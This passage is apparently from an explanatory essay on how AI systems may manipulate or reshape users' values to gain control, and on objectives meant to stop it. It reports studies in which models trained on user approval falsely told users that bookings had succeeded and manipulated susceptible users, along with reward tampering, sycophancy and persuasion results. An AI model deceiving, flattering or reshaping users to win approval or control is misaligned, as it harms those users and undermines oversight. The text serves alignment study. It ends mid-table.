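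But developers often add an outer loop that trains many copies of a program, periodically compares their records, and replaces the worst with variants of the best. Programs trained this way sometimes learned to make the sacrifice, because copies that had improved their own future had better records when the loop compared them. In a simulated news service, the same kind of loop made the program better at predicting clicks, and also made users' interests change faster and further. Krueger and his co-authors prevented the effect in their simple game by regularly moving each copy to a different environment, so that it didn't benefit from the changes it had caused.

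Four years later, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues moved from toy programs to language models in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained small models to win approval from simulated users in conversations such as therapy sessions, requests for advice and trip bookings. Some models learned to tell users that a booking had succeeded when it had failed. In therapy sessions, models encouraged some users' harmful habits because those users approved of it.

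In one experiment, only 2% of the simulated users would reward manipulation. The models learned to recognise these users from what they wrote, and to manipulate them while treating everyone else properly. Such behaviour is easy to miss, because an inspector who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none with a susceptible user (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36). Williams and colleagues tried adding ordinary safety training and using a second model to filter out bad answers. These measures helped in some settings, but in others the models learned subtler manipulation.

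Another language model simulated the users in these experiments, and the researchers decided how easily users would reward bad behaviour. The results therefore show what training can produce when some users reward manipulation, but not how many real users do.

Evidence from real users came in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users and agreed with them far too readily, and OpenAI began withdrawing it after three days. The company later said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought this had weakened the main signal that had been limiting flattery. Some of its expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but users in a trial seemed to like it.

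OpenAI had changed several things at once, so we can't be sure how much the ratings contributed. The company also didn't measure whether a few days of flattery changed anyone's opinion of themselves. But the episode does confirm the part of the theory about training. The developers wanted a more helpful model, but users' immediate approval favoured a more flattering one.

The same conflict appears with a more recent system. *Who's in Charge?* reports that users of Anthropic's Claude gave higher ratings to conversations that had more potential to disempower them.

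### Beliefs after one conversation

AI can now persuade people better than skilled humans can, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI or a person who tried to persuade them, and rated it again. In the first experiment, a conversation typically lasted 14 minutes. The control group chatted with an AI about a nonpolitical topic.

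| Persuader | Average shift in agreement, in points |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary participants | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after about eight hours of coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 to 14 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight hours, and could win up to £1,000. No individual persuader did better than the AI once the researchers allowed for chance. Of the people who began by opposing a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% across the groups of human persuaders.

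The AI's advantage came mainly from how much it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost immediately, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The unrestricted AI made about 37 factual claims in a conversation, compared with 12 for the restricted one, and the number of claims predicted how persuasive each type of persuader was.

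It is hard to say how much of this was informing people without changing their values. Participants could barely tell true claims from false ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether participants felt the persuader had made things up. They felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones.

Most of the effect also faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, and 2,782 of them rated the proposals once more. In this group, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

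As a rough comparison, suppose Ana's attachment of 20 units corresponds to 100 on the rating scale. To get it below 5 units, the AI has to lower her rating by more than 75 points. One conversation would leave her rating about 2 points lower several months later. If the lasting effects simply added up, forty weekly conversations would be enough, which would take less than a year.

That assumption is quite uncertain, because Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test the same argument repeatedly on the same person. The first conversations might use up the best arguments, or Ana might grow suspicious. And someone who changes her mind about a policy may still care about the same things, whereas the AI has to change something Ana cares about for its own sake.

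Suspicion does seem to help people resist manipulation. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, 488 people asked an AI for advice while it secretly pursued a harmful objective. Some used an interface that labelled the AI's tactics, such as flattery or appeals to authority, and explained what it might be trying to achieve. Their beliefs moved 78% less towards the AI's objective than the beliefs of people without the interface.

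With a reduction of that size, the flattery would lower Ana's attachment by about 4 units instead of 19. Her attachment would stay near 16, and the AI would gain by leaving her alone. The experiment doesn't show that disclosure works equally well against sound arguments, which remain sound when honestly labeled. It also didn't test whether people keep reading the labels after months with a familiar assistant.

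### Behaviour, and what reliance does to it

Persuasion can change what people do as well as what they say. In the fourth experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence over the control group, and an AI increased it by 21.3 pence. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another chance to donate. Neither effect was detectable then, so there was no sign that participants had become more generous.

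For an AI that acts quickly, a temporary effect might be enough. Ana would only have to weaken for an afternoon to sign a document that permanently hands over control of her finances. She would mind the next morning, so the AI would still lose the 20 a year it was trying to avoid losing, but it would already have the signed document.

People's behaviour can also change more slowly, as they come to rely on AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired, describes early evidence that relying on AI tools can weaken critical thinking, as well as *automation bias*, the tendency to trust an automated system's output without checking it enough. It also reports that AI-written content can persuade people as well as human-written content in experiments, and that people use AI for manipulation in the real world, but not yet widely. The later experiments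 with debaters and canvassers suggest that this comparison with humans understates how persuasive AI can be in text conversations.

Losing a skill changes the AI's calculation without changing what the person values. Suppose that after some years of leaving decisions to the AI, Ana would get only 45 from her own choices instead of 50. The gain from the AI's choices rises from 8 to 13, so her attachment needs to fall only below 10 instead of below 5. An AI could therefore satisfy premise 3 partly by making Ana worse at running her life, without persuading her of anything. This needn't lower the welfare total, because from then on the total depends on the AI's choices rather than hers.

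### Lasting values

*Who's in Charge?* looked for signs of disempowerment in ordinary use, using an automated method to examine 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. It distinguished between conversations that might distort a person's beliefs about reality, their value judgements, or their actions, which is close to the distinction that matters for Ana.

Severe cases were rare. The team estimated that roughly one in 1,300 conversations had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, which would be about 76,000 a day for a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations. About one in 300 conversations showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, and these signs tended to occur alongside disempowerment. Software development made up about 40% of use and carried very little risk.

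The team found fewer conversations in which the distortion seemed to have happened than conversations with the potential for it. If a user asks Claude to judge who is right in a quarrel and accepts the answer without question, the conversation might distort her value judgement. But it doesn't show whether she still holds the opinion she took from Claude a year later, or whether she had always preferred to let others judge. To learn that, researchers would have to follow the same people over time.

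Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI ran a four-week trial in 2025 with 981 people, who sent more than 300,000 messages to a chatbot. The researchers varied whether people used text or one of two voices, and whether they talked about personal matters, impersonal ones or whatever they liked. People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable at the end. But participants chose how much to use it, so lonely people may have used it more. The trial was also short compared with Ana's forty years, and it measured people's loneliness and dependence rather than what they cared about.

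Emotional dependence and a weaker attachment to control can each occur without the other, though they may seem close. Someone who needs a chatbot's company every evening can still be furious if it moves her savings, and someone else can hand over every decision to an AI that she would never think of talking to.

None of these studies shows an AI lowering people's attachment to control. The delegation experiments measured people's wish to decide at a single point in time and didn't try to change it. The persuasion experiments did try to change people, but they measured policy opinions, beliefs and donations. So the evidence for the part of premise 3 that Ana's case depends on is indirect: people partly adjust to restrictions they can't escape, and AI systems can change opinions, mostly for a short time.

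Researchers could test it more directly by giving some people an assistant that manages their money for a year, giving others none, and using the pricing method of Bartling and colleagues on everyone before and after. Because that method compares lotteries whose chances people know, it can separate a weaker wish to decide from a belief that the assistant decides well. The two would be hard to tell apart in a simple survey of how many decisions people hand over. If the premium fell from 17% to 5% among people with the assistant and stayed the same among the others, that would be good evidence that the assistant had weakened their wish to decide for its own sake.

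Such a trial would show what an ordinary assistant does as a side effect, but not what an AI could do if it set out to remove the wish for control. Researchers could hardly run an experiment to test that. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* measured short-term shifts in belief partly because studies of manipulation should not do participants lasting harm, and premise 3 requires a lasting change.

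## Judging the AI by preferences it did not shape

Even if an AI could easily lower Ana's attachment to control, it would gain from doing so only if it were then scored by her new values, as premise 4 assumes. A designer can reject that premise by writing an objective that scores the AI by values its own actions did not help to form. The simplest candidates are the values Ana has on the day she first switches the AI on.

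### The values she starts with

In the changing-reward model, the *initial reward* objective tells the AI to maximise

the sum of R_θ₀(s_t, a_t, s_t+1) over all steps t,

where θ₀ is the person's cognitive state at the first step. However much Ana changes, the values she began with score every year. Reshaping her then scores 1,457 over forty years, against 2,000 for leaving her alone, and a longer horizon only widens the gap.

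In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) analyse a related rule for AI systems that can alter their own reward function. They trace the rule to a 2007 proposal by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. At each step k, the agent simulates the future and scores all of it with its current reward function. If Θ_t is the setting of the reward function at step t, the agent maximises the sum of R(S_t; Θ_k) instead of the sum of R(S_t; Θ_t), so it gains nothing by giving its later self a more generous function.

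The rule doesn't specify whether the agent should plan for the possibility that its later self will follow a different function. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, a robot can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its designers want diamonds, but its reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. A user corrects the mistake if the robot passes by, and two floor tiles let the robot change the rewards for rocks and diamonds itself. An ordinary reward maximiser makes both rewards positive and collects everything. A robot that uses its current function and foresees the correction avoids the user and collects rocks. A robot that uses its current function but plans as if it will always keep that function has no reason to avoid the user, so the user corrects it and it collects diamonds.

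This helps with Dai's time-of-decision rule, under which the AI froze its own objective. An AI would do that only if it foresaw its later objective and planned around it. An AI that planned as if today's objective would last could protect 30-year-old Ana's wish to decide, and still follow her new wishes if she lost interest at 60.

But the argument assumes that the reward function affects the world only through what the agent does. That is plausible if the reward function is a file inside a robot, but false if it is Ana's values, because those also guide Ana's own actions.

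In the soup-making game, for example, suppose the person at first enjoys only delivering plates. She wanders into a far corner, where she could pick up an onion and carry it back with almost no extra effort, raising the team's score. But delivering one onion would make her start to enjoy delivering onions, and she would then spend time on that, which is worth less by her original values than delivering plates. As *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* points out, a robot scored by those original values has an incentive to stop her from delivering the onion.

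Lock-in of this kind is worse when the starting values are bad. If Bob already believes conspiracy theories before the AI interacts with him, the best policy by his initial values is to keep him a believer, and to convert him again if he recovers by chance. Measuring his values again every year might not help, since a believer would ask to remain one. A therapy chatbot trained on a patient's first opinions might also encourage habits of thought that he would otherwise have come to question.

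Suppose that at 60, with nobody influencing her, Ana's attachment would fall from 20 to 1. She asks the AI to take over, and it refuses because she would have hated the idea at 30. For the last ten of her forty years she gets 50 a year instead of 57, so she loses 70 in all. That looks modest next to the 543 she would have lost, by her original values, if the AI had reshaped her. Someone who cares mostly about Ana might accept the smaller loss to avoid the larger one. That would be much harder to accept for a whole society that had built the AI while it still kept slaves.

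### Derek becomes a poet

An AI scored by people's initial values can still have a reason to move them away from those values, as a case that the Berkeley researchers adapted from Parfit shows. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, though his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he lived as a poet, he would come to hate it.

Suppose a year of poetry is worth 10 by Derek's ambitious values, and a year without it is worth nothing. An AI that uses those values for every year will push him into poetry and keep him there. In the Berkeley researchers' figures, each step of this life is worth −10 by the values he ends up with. The AI gains nothing from changing Derek's values, but the change is a by-product of the life his old values rank highest, and the objective gives the AI no reason to avoid it.

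In another of their examples, a man drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one less than he aims for. The AI can get him to two only by making him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three. His score then rises from −1 to 0, the best possible, by his original values, but is −5 by his anxious new ones.

Derek's case is less clear than Bob's. He wanted to be a poet even if it made him less happy, so a defender of the objective could say that the AI gave him what he cared about most. That defense would be more convincing if he had asked for the push or if the AI let him stop, but the objective gives no weight to his later wish to stop.

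### The values she would have had anyway

To avoid lock-in, a designer could let Ana's values move, but only as they would have moved without the AI. The *natural shifts* objective is to maximise

the sum over all steps t, and all cognitive states θ, of P(θ_t = θ | the AI always does nothing) × R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_t+1).

At each step, the AI scores what happens by every set of values Ana might have had by then if the AI had done nothing, weighting each set by its probability. Changing her values doesn't alter those probabilities, so it doesn't raise the AI's score.

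Suppose that Ana, left to herself, has a probability p of still having an attachment of 20 at 60, and that otherwise it would have fallen to 1. Her expected attachment is then 20p + (1 − p). The AI takes over at 60 only if this is below the gain of 8, which means that p is below about 0.37. The chance that her attachment would have fallen to 1 must therefore be above about 63%.

But the real Ana has lived with the AI. Perhaps its good advice has made managing her affairs a pleasure, and at 60 she minds being overridden as much as ever. If the AI is confident that she would have lost interest without its influence, it takes over anyway, acting on a change she never made, and she gets 38 a year instead of 50. Under initial reward, the problem was that the AI ignored a change she had made.

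The objective doesn't help Derek either. Without the AI he would have kept his ambition, so his natural values are his initial ones. The same is true of the news reader who becomes disillusioned by clickbait. Ten pieces of clickbait score 30 by her initial, trusting values and ten ordinary articles score 20, but the clickbait scores only 3 by the values she has at each step.

| Whose values score each step | Bob, starting with his original values | Derek | The trusting reader, over ten articles |
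| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Those held at that step | Converts him | Leaves him alone | Ordinary news until the last article, then clickbait |
| Those held at the start | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | Clickbait every time |
| Those held if the AI had done nothing | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | Clickbait every time |

One problem in the reader's case is that she gives clickbait a high score because she is wrong about what the article contains. An AI whose objective used her corrected beliefs would probably not show her clickbait. Derek may have no false belief to correct, since he accepted from the start that poetry might make him miserable.

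People's values can also change for the worse without an AI's influence. Suppose a woman would have grown suspicious and fearful in a lonely old age, but an AI's company has kept her cheerful. The AI would still score her last years by the fearful values she would otherwise have had. A designer who chooses this standard gives up on letting the AI help people develop better values than they would have reached without it.

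### Ignoring one route to the reward

Ana's AI can raise its score by choosing her a better pension, or by making her care less about who chose it. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes counting gains of the first kind and ignoring gains of the second. The paper calls a part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to say what we want for it and easy to do harm by deliberately steering it. People's preferences are one of its leading examples.

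The AI compares each action a with a default action ā. Let Z be the delicate part of the world. Then

score of a = the total reward that would follow from a if Z took the course it would have taken under ā.

Suppose Z is Ana's attachment to control, and it would stay at 20 under the default. The calculation then uses 20 regardless of how the drug or the flattery would actually affect her. Reshaping her and taking over scores at most 40 × 38 = 1,520, so the AI leaves her alone.

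In a small worked example from Farquhar and colleagues, a robot has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way is too slow and earns only 1. The short way, beside a river, earns 10, but a person is blocking it. An ordinary reward maximiser pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. The path-specific robot scores its plans as if the person would stay on the path whatever it did, so pushing adds nothing to the score and it goes the long way.

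The robot still reacts to where the person really is. If she falls in, it takes the short way, even if it pushed her in by mistake, which can happen in a version where the robot moves at random one time in ten. Farquhar and colleagues say that this flexibility is often what we want. It is more troubling in Ana's case, because an AI that weakened her attachment by accident, with no incentive to do so, would then take over. Natural-shifts scoring from the first day would prevent this, because it would still use the attachment she would otherwise have had.

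Removing the incentive therefore keeps people safe only if their preferences are *stable*, meaning that unintended side effects are unlikely to do harm. The paper compares a stable preference to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure in the right places but survives being used as a mallet. Political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already face influence from many directions. But if the articles that most interest a reader also radicalise her, a system that picks articles to interest her will radicalise her even with no incentive to do so.

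In Krueger and his co-authors' simulated news service, users come to like whatever they see. In a test on this service, treating users' preferences as delicate slowed the drift in their interests with no meaningful loss of accuracy, but didn't stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift. The earlier remedy, moving each program to a different environment, slowed the drift at first but eventually led to more drift.

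Designers also have to decide how Z would have changed under the default. They can simulate a trusted default policy, use a rule of thumb for how preferences usually develop, or hold preferences at their present values. Simulating the default policy did slightly better than the other two in the news simulation, but the dynamics there were known exactly, and nobody knows exactly how Ana's preferences would change.

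### Learning values without steering the lesson

So far we have taken Ana's values as given, but a real AI would have to learn them, and if it acts while learning, it may be able to steer what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) describes a child who asks a parent which career to aim for. The child can get a reward of 10 if the right goal is to become a banker, but only 1 if it is to become a doctor. If the mother will certainly say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child chooses the answer by choosing whom to ask. It will ask the mother even if doing so lowers its reward by 1 under either goal, because 9 is still more than the 1 it would get by asking the father.

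They call a learning process *uninfluenceable* if

P(R | h) = the sum over all possible environments μ of P(R | μ) × P(μ | h),

where R is a reward function and h is everything the AI has done and observed. In words, facts about the world settle which reward function is right, and the AI's actions can only help it to discover those facts. If both parents are certain to agree, for example, asking either one reveals the same fact.

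A weaker condition is that the AI's actions must not change, on average, the reward function it ends up with. Armstrong and colleagues call such a process *unriggable* and show that this isn't always enough. Suppose a coin toss decides which side a program plays in chess, and the program is rewarded if that side wins. Before the toss, the program can swap the rewards so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. With or without the swap, the program has a one-half chance of being rewarded for a white win and a one-half chance of being rewarded for a black win, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the program swaps the rewards.

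Their remedy can make any learning process uninfluenceable. Imagine telling an AI to follow the instructions in an envelope:

- If someone wrote them an hour ago, the AI can't affect them.
- If someone will write them in an hour's time, the AI can write its own.
- If the AI must follow whatever someone would have written in an hour's time had nobody switched it on, it can still put a note in the envelope, but the note tells it nothing about what it should do.

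In Ana's case, the first envelope is like initial reward, the second is like scoring by her values at the end, and the third is close to natural shifts.

Armstrong and colleagues tested the idea on a grid of twelve squares, with money in one direction, a stethoscope in the other, and a parent on either side. When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the ordinary learner avoided asking them. Until it asked, it valued going for the money at half of 10, minus 0.1 for the step, or 4.9. By the correct standard, this behaviour scored −0.1. A learner that used the third kind of envelope went straight for the stethoscope and scored 0.9. An AI could similarly avoid asking Ana a question because it predicts an inconvenient answer.

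One drawback is that an AI that follows the preferences a person would have had without it may ignore a real correction. Suppose Ana has time for a choir only because the AI handles her tax returns. She makes a friend there, and after long conversations with this friend, she decides that she wants less help from the AI. Without the AI she would never have joined the choir, so the AI disregards her decision. Everitt and colleagues note this weakness and add that such an AI may still have reason to seek information by unpleasant means, such as forceful interrogation.

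Another approach is *direct learning*, in which the AI treats the person's intended reward function as an unknown fact and everything she says as evidence about it, so it can't gain by changing that function. But the AI's designers have to specify how likely she is to say each thing, given what she really wants. If they assume that she always speaks more or less rationally in pursuit of her own goals, they leave out the possibility that the AI has flattered her into saying something. The AI would then take her new contentment as evidence of what she wanted all along.

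This approach also conflicts with keeping AI systems correctable. According to Armstrong and colleagues, a learning process that people can modify while the AI runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers would need to settle a great deal in advance. Everitt and colleagues suggest having the AI learn by an uninfluenceable process but plan as if nobody will ever replace that process, so that it has no reason to resist if people do. This seems the better design, although it again relies on the assumption that what the AI learns from doesn't affect the world in other ways.

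### One privileged set of values

Designers could also choose a single set of values, θ*, and have the AI maximise the sum of R_θ*(s_t, a_t, s_t+1). Nothing the AI does to Ana changes θ*, and unlike her initial values, θ* can leave out her mistakes and prejudices. If the designers choose well, this objective works in most cases. It still fails Derek if θ* includes his ambition, because the AI will again push him into a life he comes to hate.

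A bad choice of θ* can be worse for Ana than reshaping. Suppose the designers decide that a wise person would hardly mind who makes her decisions, and set her attachment in θ* at 1. Overriding her then scores 57 a year, or 2,280 over forty years. The AI doesn't need to change her first, since her actual attachment of 20 doesn't count. It overrides her at once and she minds every year, so by her own values she gets 1,520 over the same period.

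The best-known proposal for choosing θ* is the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's *coherent extrapolated volition*, from 2004. Roughly, the AI should be guided by what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish to be. Yudkowsky meant this for humanity as a whole, but the idea also applies to one person. It resembles an older view in ethics that we should judge things as an ideal observer would. The philosopher Roderick Firth defended that view in 1952 and required the observer to be omniscient.

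Ana's ideal self doesn't exist, so nobody can ask her what she wants. The alternative is to infer it from what Ana does now, which requires separating her values from her errors. An AI using current methods may infer that a weak chess player is trying to lose. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* cites results showing that learning people's biases from their behaviour is impossible in general without further assumptions. It also questions whether a person has one true set of values. Ana might be content to delegate after one kind of careful reflection, but fiercely defend her independence after another.

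### When nobody lives without AI

Natural shifts, the hypothetical envelope and the fullest version of the path-specific objective all depend on a baseline, which is how Ana's values would have developed without the AI. This baseline is easy to define for one app over one week, but hard to define once AI has helped choose her job, her doctor and the news her friends read.

In some cases there is no baseline for part or all of a person's life. Suppose the AI detects a cancer that would have killed Ana in the twelfth year. She has no natural values for the AI to use in the remaining twenty-eight years, because without it she would have been dead. A child whose parents met through an AI system has no baseline at any age, since the child would not have been born without that system.

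Other AI systems create a different problem. If Ana hadn't bought this assistant, she would have bought one from a rival company, which would have lowered her attachment to 1. This assistant may then take over as soon as that drop would have happened, and the same reasoning applies to the rival assistant. So each company can claim that its product merely respects the values she would have had anyway. Removing all AI from the comparison avoids this, but requires guessing how Ana would have lived in a society that no longer exists.

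Experiments can't fully settle the matter, because Ana can't live both lives. Farquhar and colleagues note that, beyond a single step, no experiment can identify the effects their objective depends on unless designers add assumptions or use a simulator.

One answer is to replace "without the AI" with a default that designers can specify. Everitt and colleagues use a fixed, safe policy that influences the person's instructions as little as possible. For Ana, it might be an assistant that answers factual questions and carries out orders but never volunteers advice. The AI would estimate what she would want after years with that assistant, in the same society and with the same medicine. This deals with the cancer if the default assistant also has to report it. If the same causes shape people's values in both situations, the AI can also learn something about the default from experience. But choosing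 the default is a moral decision, and one that never volunteers advice may leave people worse informed than they would like.

Another answer is to restart the comparison at every decision, from the person as she is now. The AI then has to imagine only a short stretch of a different life. However, this does not prevent slow drift. Suppose that having help lowers Ana's attachment by a tenth each year, as a side effect. After nine years it is about 7.7, below the gain of 8, and the AI overrides her, even though it never had an incentive to change her. A baseline fixed on the first day would have prevented this, but by the ninth year it would be largely guesswork.

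Designers could also observe people who don't use the AI. If a company withheld its assistant from one customer in fifty, it could compare how the wish for control changed in each group. This would give an average rather than Ana's own baseline, and the people without the assistant would still live among people who had it. Still, the comparison might have detected the drift in the last example within a few years. The Berkeley researchers recommend extra caution about influence in areas where nobody can say what doing nothing would mean. That is sensible, but once AI is part of everything, those areas include nearly all of life.

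### From small grids to people

Initial reward comes closest to ordinary practice. Developers who train a chatbot against a fixed preference model are, on one reading, scoring it by initial values. The resemblance is loose because the raters are often not the users, and they judge answers after being affected by them.

The evidence for the other repairs discussed here comes from very simple worlds, such as the simulated news service and the twelve-square grid. Everitt and colleagues reasoned mainly from diagrams of cause and effect, and said the next step was to develop practical algorithms and test them empirically. Among the work that *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* mentions, the closest attempt to estimate how preferences develop is from 2022, by Micah Carroll and others, and it also used simulated users.

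Applying this to real people raises a problem that simulations don't have. In a simulation, the programmer knows which variable holds the preferences and can set it back to its old value. With Ana, someone would first have to separate her attachment to control from her beliefs about the AI's competence. If she hands over her pension because the AI has chosen well for ten years, an objective that treats her trust as delicate will ignore good evidence, but if the objective leaves her trust unprotected, it will reward the AI for winning it by flattery.

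## Limiting how far the AI may change preferences

Scoring an AI by values it did not shape takes away its reward for changing people's values but, as Derek's case showed, the AI may still change them as a side effect. A designer could instead forbid the AI to influence what people want, or limit how much it may do so.

### No change at all

The strictest rule in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* is *constrained real-time reward*. The AI maximises real-time reward, but only among policies for which

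P(θ₀, θ₁, … | the AI's policy) = P(θ₀, θ₁, … | the AI always does nothing).

The AI may satisfy whatever values Ana has at each time, but it must leave every course her values could take exactly as likely as if it had done nothing. This rule avoids lock-in, because if Ana would have lost interest in running her own affairs at 60, the AI may take over then. It also protects Derek, since making him a poet would change his values.

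The drawback of this rule is that the AI can hardly do anything. A cognitive state θ includes beliefs and moods as well as preferences, so on a literal reading of the rule, the AI isn't allowed to tell Ana about the fees on her savings plan unless she would have found out anyway. It also can't help anyone develop better values than they would have reached alone. In all five of the paper's main examples, the best policy under this rule is to do nothing, if we count showing ordinary news as doing nothing.

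The rule is strict but has a loophole. It fixes how likely Ana's values are to take each course, but not the circumstances in which they take it. Suppose that at 60, left to herself, she has an even chance of losing interest in control and, independently, an even chance of having complicated finances. The AI's choices are worth 16 a year more than hers if her finances are complicated, and no more than hers otherwise. Her attachment to control is 20 if she keeps her interest and 1 if she loses it, so the AI gains by taking over only when she has lost interest and her finances are complicated. There is a one in four chance of this, and taking over is then worth 15 a year.

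Now suppose the AI secretly makes Ana lose interest whenever her finances become complicated and keeps her interested whenever they don't. Her chance of losing interest is still one half, so the AI has obeyed the rule, but its expected gain has doubled from 3.75 a year to 7.5. The chess program that swapped its rewards before the coin toss used the same trick. A designer could prevent this by also holding fixed how Ana's values depend on her circumstances, which would leave the AI even less freedom.

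### One step at a time

An AI with a *myopic* objective aims only to maximize the immediate reward of each action, R_θt(s_t, a_t, s_t+1). It therefore has no reason to change Ana today to make her easier to please tomorrow.

How well this protects her depends on how much time one step covers. In the original one-year example, reshaping her and then taking over gave 54 within the year, while leaving her alone gave 50. An AI that treats a year as one step would therefore reshape her. If a step is a day, the AI would leave her values alone, because the unsettled weeks come before the gains.

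Clickbait remains a problem even with short steps, and the myopic AI also pushes Derek into poetry. It can't plan a campaign of manipulation, but it loses abilities that people want it to have, such as planning a course of lessons on a difficult idea.

### Penalising the shift

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tried a more flexible approach in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They listed a few courses users' preferences could take that they trusted not to be very harmful, called these *safe shifts*, and penalised a recommender system for moving users away from them. They didn't claim to know which changes in preferences are good.

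They used two safe courses that a user's preferences could take as comparisons. In one, the user's initial preferences never change. In the other, preferences develop as they would if the system chose items at random. The ideal second comparison would be a user who could take in all the available content and choose freely. Nobody can collect data from such a person, so they used random selection, which at least removes the system's power to steer.

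Let r(u) be how engaging a chosen item is to someone with preferences u. At each step, the penalised system's score is

r(u_t) + ν₁ r(u₀) + ν₂ r(u_t^random),

where u_t stands for the user's actual preferences, u₀ for the initial ones and u_t^random for those the user would have had with random selection. The weights ν₁ and ν₂ set how much the safe courses count, and in the experiments all three terms counted equally. An item that appeals only to preferences the system has created scores well on the first term and badly on the others.

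Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users. Each user's preferences were a direction on a circle, and items closer to that direction were more engaging. Users chose partly at random, and their preferences shifted towards ones that the content they expected to see would satisfy. Users in some parts of the circle chose less randomly and so were easier to please, which meant a system could gain by moving users' preferences there.

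A system trained to look ahead moved users' preferences away from where they started and concentrated them in one region. A myopic system did the same, but less strongly. The table gives total scores per interaction, averaged over 1,000 simulated interactions. The sums differ slightly from the columns because of rounding.

| Preferences used for scoring | Myopic, no penalty | Looks ahead, no penalty | Myopic, with penalty | Looks ahead, with penalty |
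| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Those held at each step | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial ones | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Those under random selection | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the system that looked ahead did best by the preferences it had helped to create and worst by the other two standards. The penalty reversed this, but lowered engagement from 7.49 to 5.28. The paper calls this drop of about 30% a slight expense, but a company that sells advertising might disagree. The rise in the sum is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the penalised system was trained to maximise that sum. Better evidence comes from the paper's plots, which show that users' preferences stayed closer to the safe courses with the penalty.

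A real company can't observe preferences directly, so the researchers also trained a neural network on what simulated users had been shown and what they chose. They used it to predict how preferences would develop under a new system. The network did almost as well as an exact calculation that used the true rules for how preferences change, although the researchers had to build in how users choose among items given their preferences.

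The network's estimates ranked the systems correctly, but some were much less accurate than others. Among the systems trained on the network's own predictions, it estimated a sum of 15.15 for the penalised one, close to the true 15.52. For the unpenalised one, which manipulated users, it estimated 7.17, more than double the true 3.36. The estimate was therefore far too high for the system that a company would most need to detect.

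The researchers deliberately chose a setting in which looking ahead would lead to manipulation, so the results can't show how often real recommender systems have the same opportunity to manipulate users. They also acknowledge that real people's preferences depend on beliefs about the world, which their simulated users didn't have.

In Ana's case, the penalty counts against reshaping but doesn't rule it out. If her values would have stayed the same without the AI, both safe courses are her original values, so we can combine the two weights into one, ν. Over forty years, reshaping scores 2,217 + 1,457ν and leaving her alone scores 2,000 + 2,000ν, so the AI leaves her alone if ν is above 0.4. If the AI's choices were worth 18 a year more than hers instead of 8, reshaping would gain 617 by the values she holds at each time and lose only 143 by her original ones, and ν would have to be above 4.3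 for the AI to leave her alone. A designer who sets the weight before knowing the stakes can't be sure it is high enough.

### Agreement among all the values a person could have

The same team's 2024 paper on changing reward functions goes further with a rule called *ParetoUD*, which treats disagreement as a reason to stop. UD stands for *unambiguous desirability*. A policy π has this property if

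EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing) for every θ the person could come to have,

where EU_θ is the expected total reward when θ scores every step. In effect, each possible set of values has a veto over anything it ranks below inaction. Among the policies that survive, the AI must pick one that is *Pareto efficient*, meaning that no other surviving policy is better by some set of values and at least as good by all the rest.

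This rule allows more than a ban on influence would. Suppose, for simplicity, that Ana could have only her original values or the reshaped ones. If the AI tells her what it knows and her own choices then give her 55 a year instead of 50, the result is better by both sets of values, so the AI may tell her even if the news changes her outlook. It may not reshape her values and take over, because by her original values that is worth 1,457, while inaction is worth 2,000. The reshaped values would favour a takeover, but under this rule a set of values can only block a policy, not require one.

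In four of the paper's five examples, the restriction rules out every policy except inaction. By Bob's original values, a single conspiracy theory scores 110 lower than doing nothing, so it is ruled out, and no other available option beats inaction by both his original and his changed values. Poetry is better than inaction by Derek's ambitious values but worse by the values he would acquire as a poet, so it is ruled out too.

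| Person | No change allowed | Myopic | ParetoUD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
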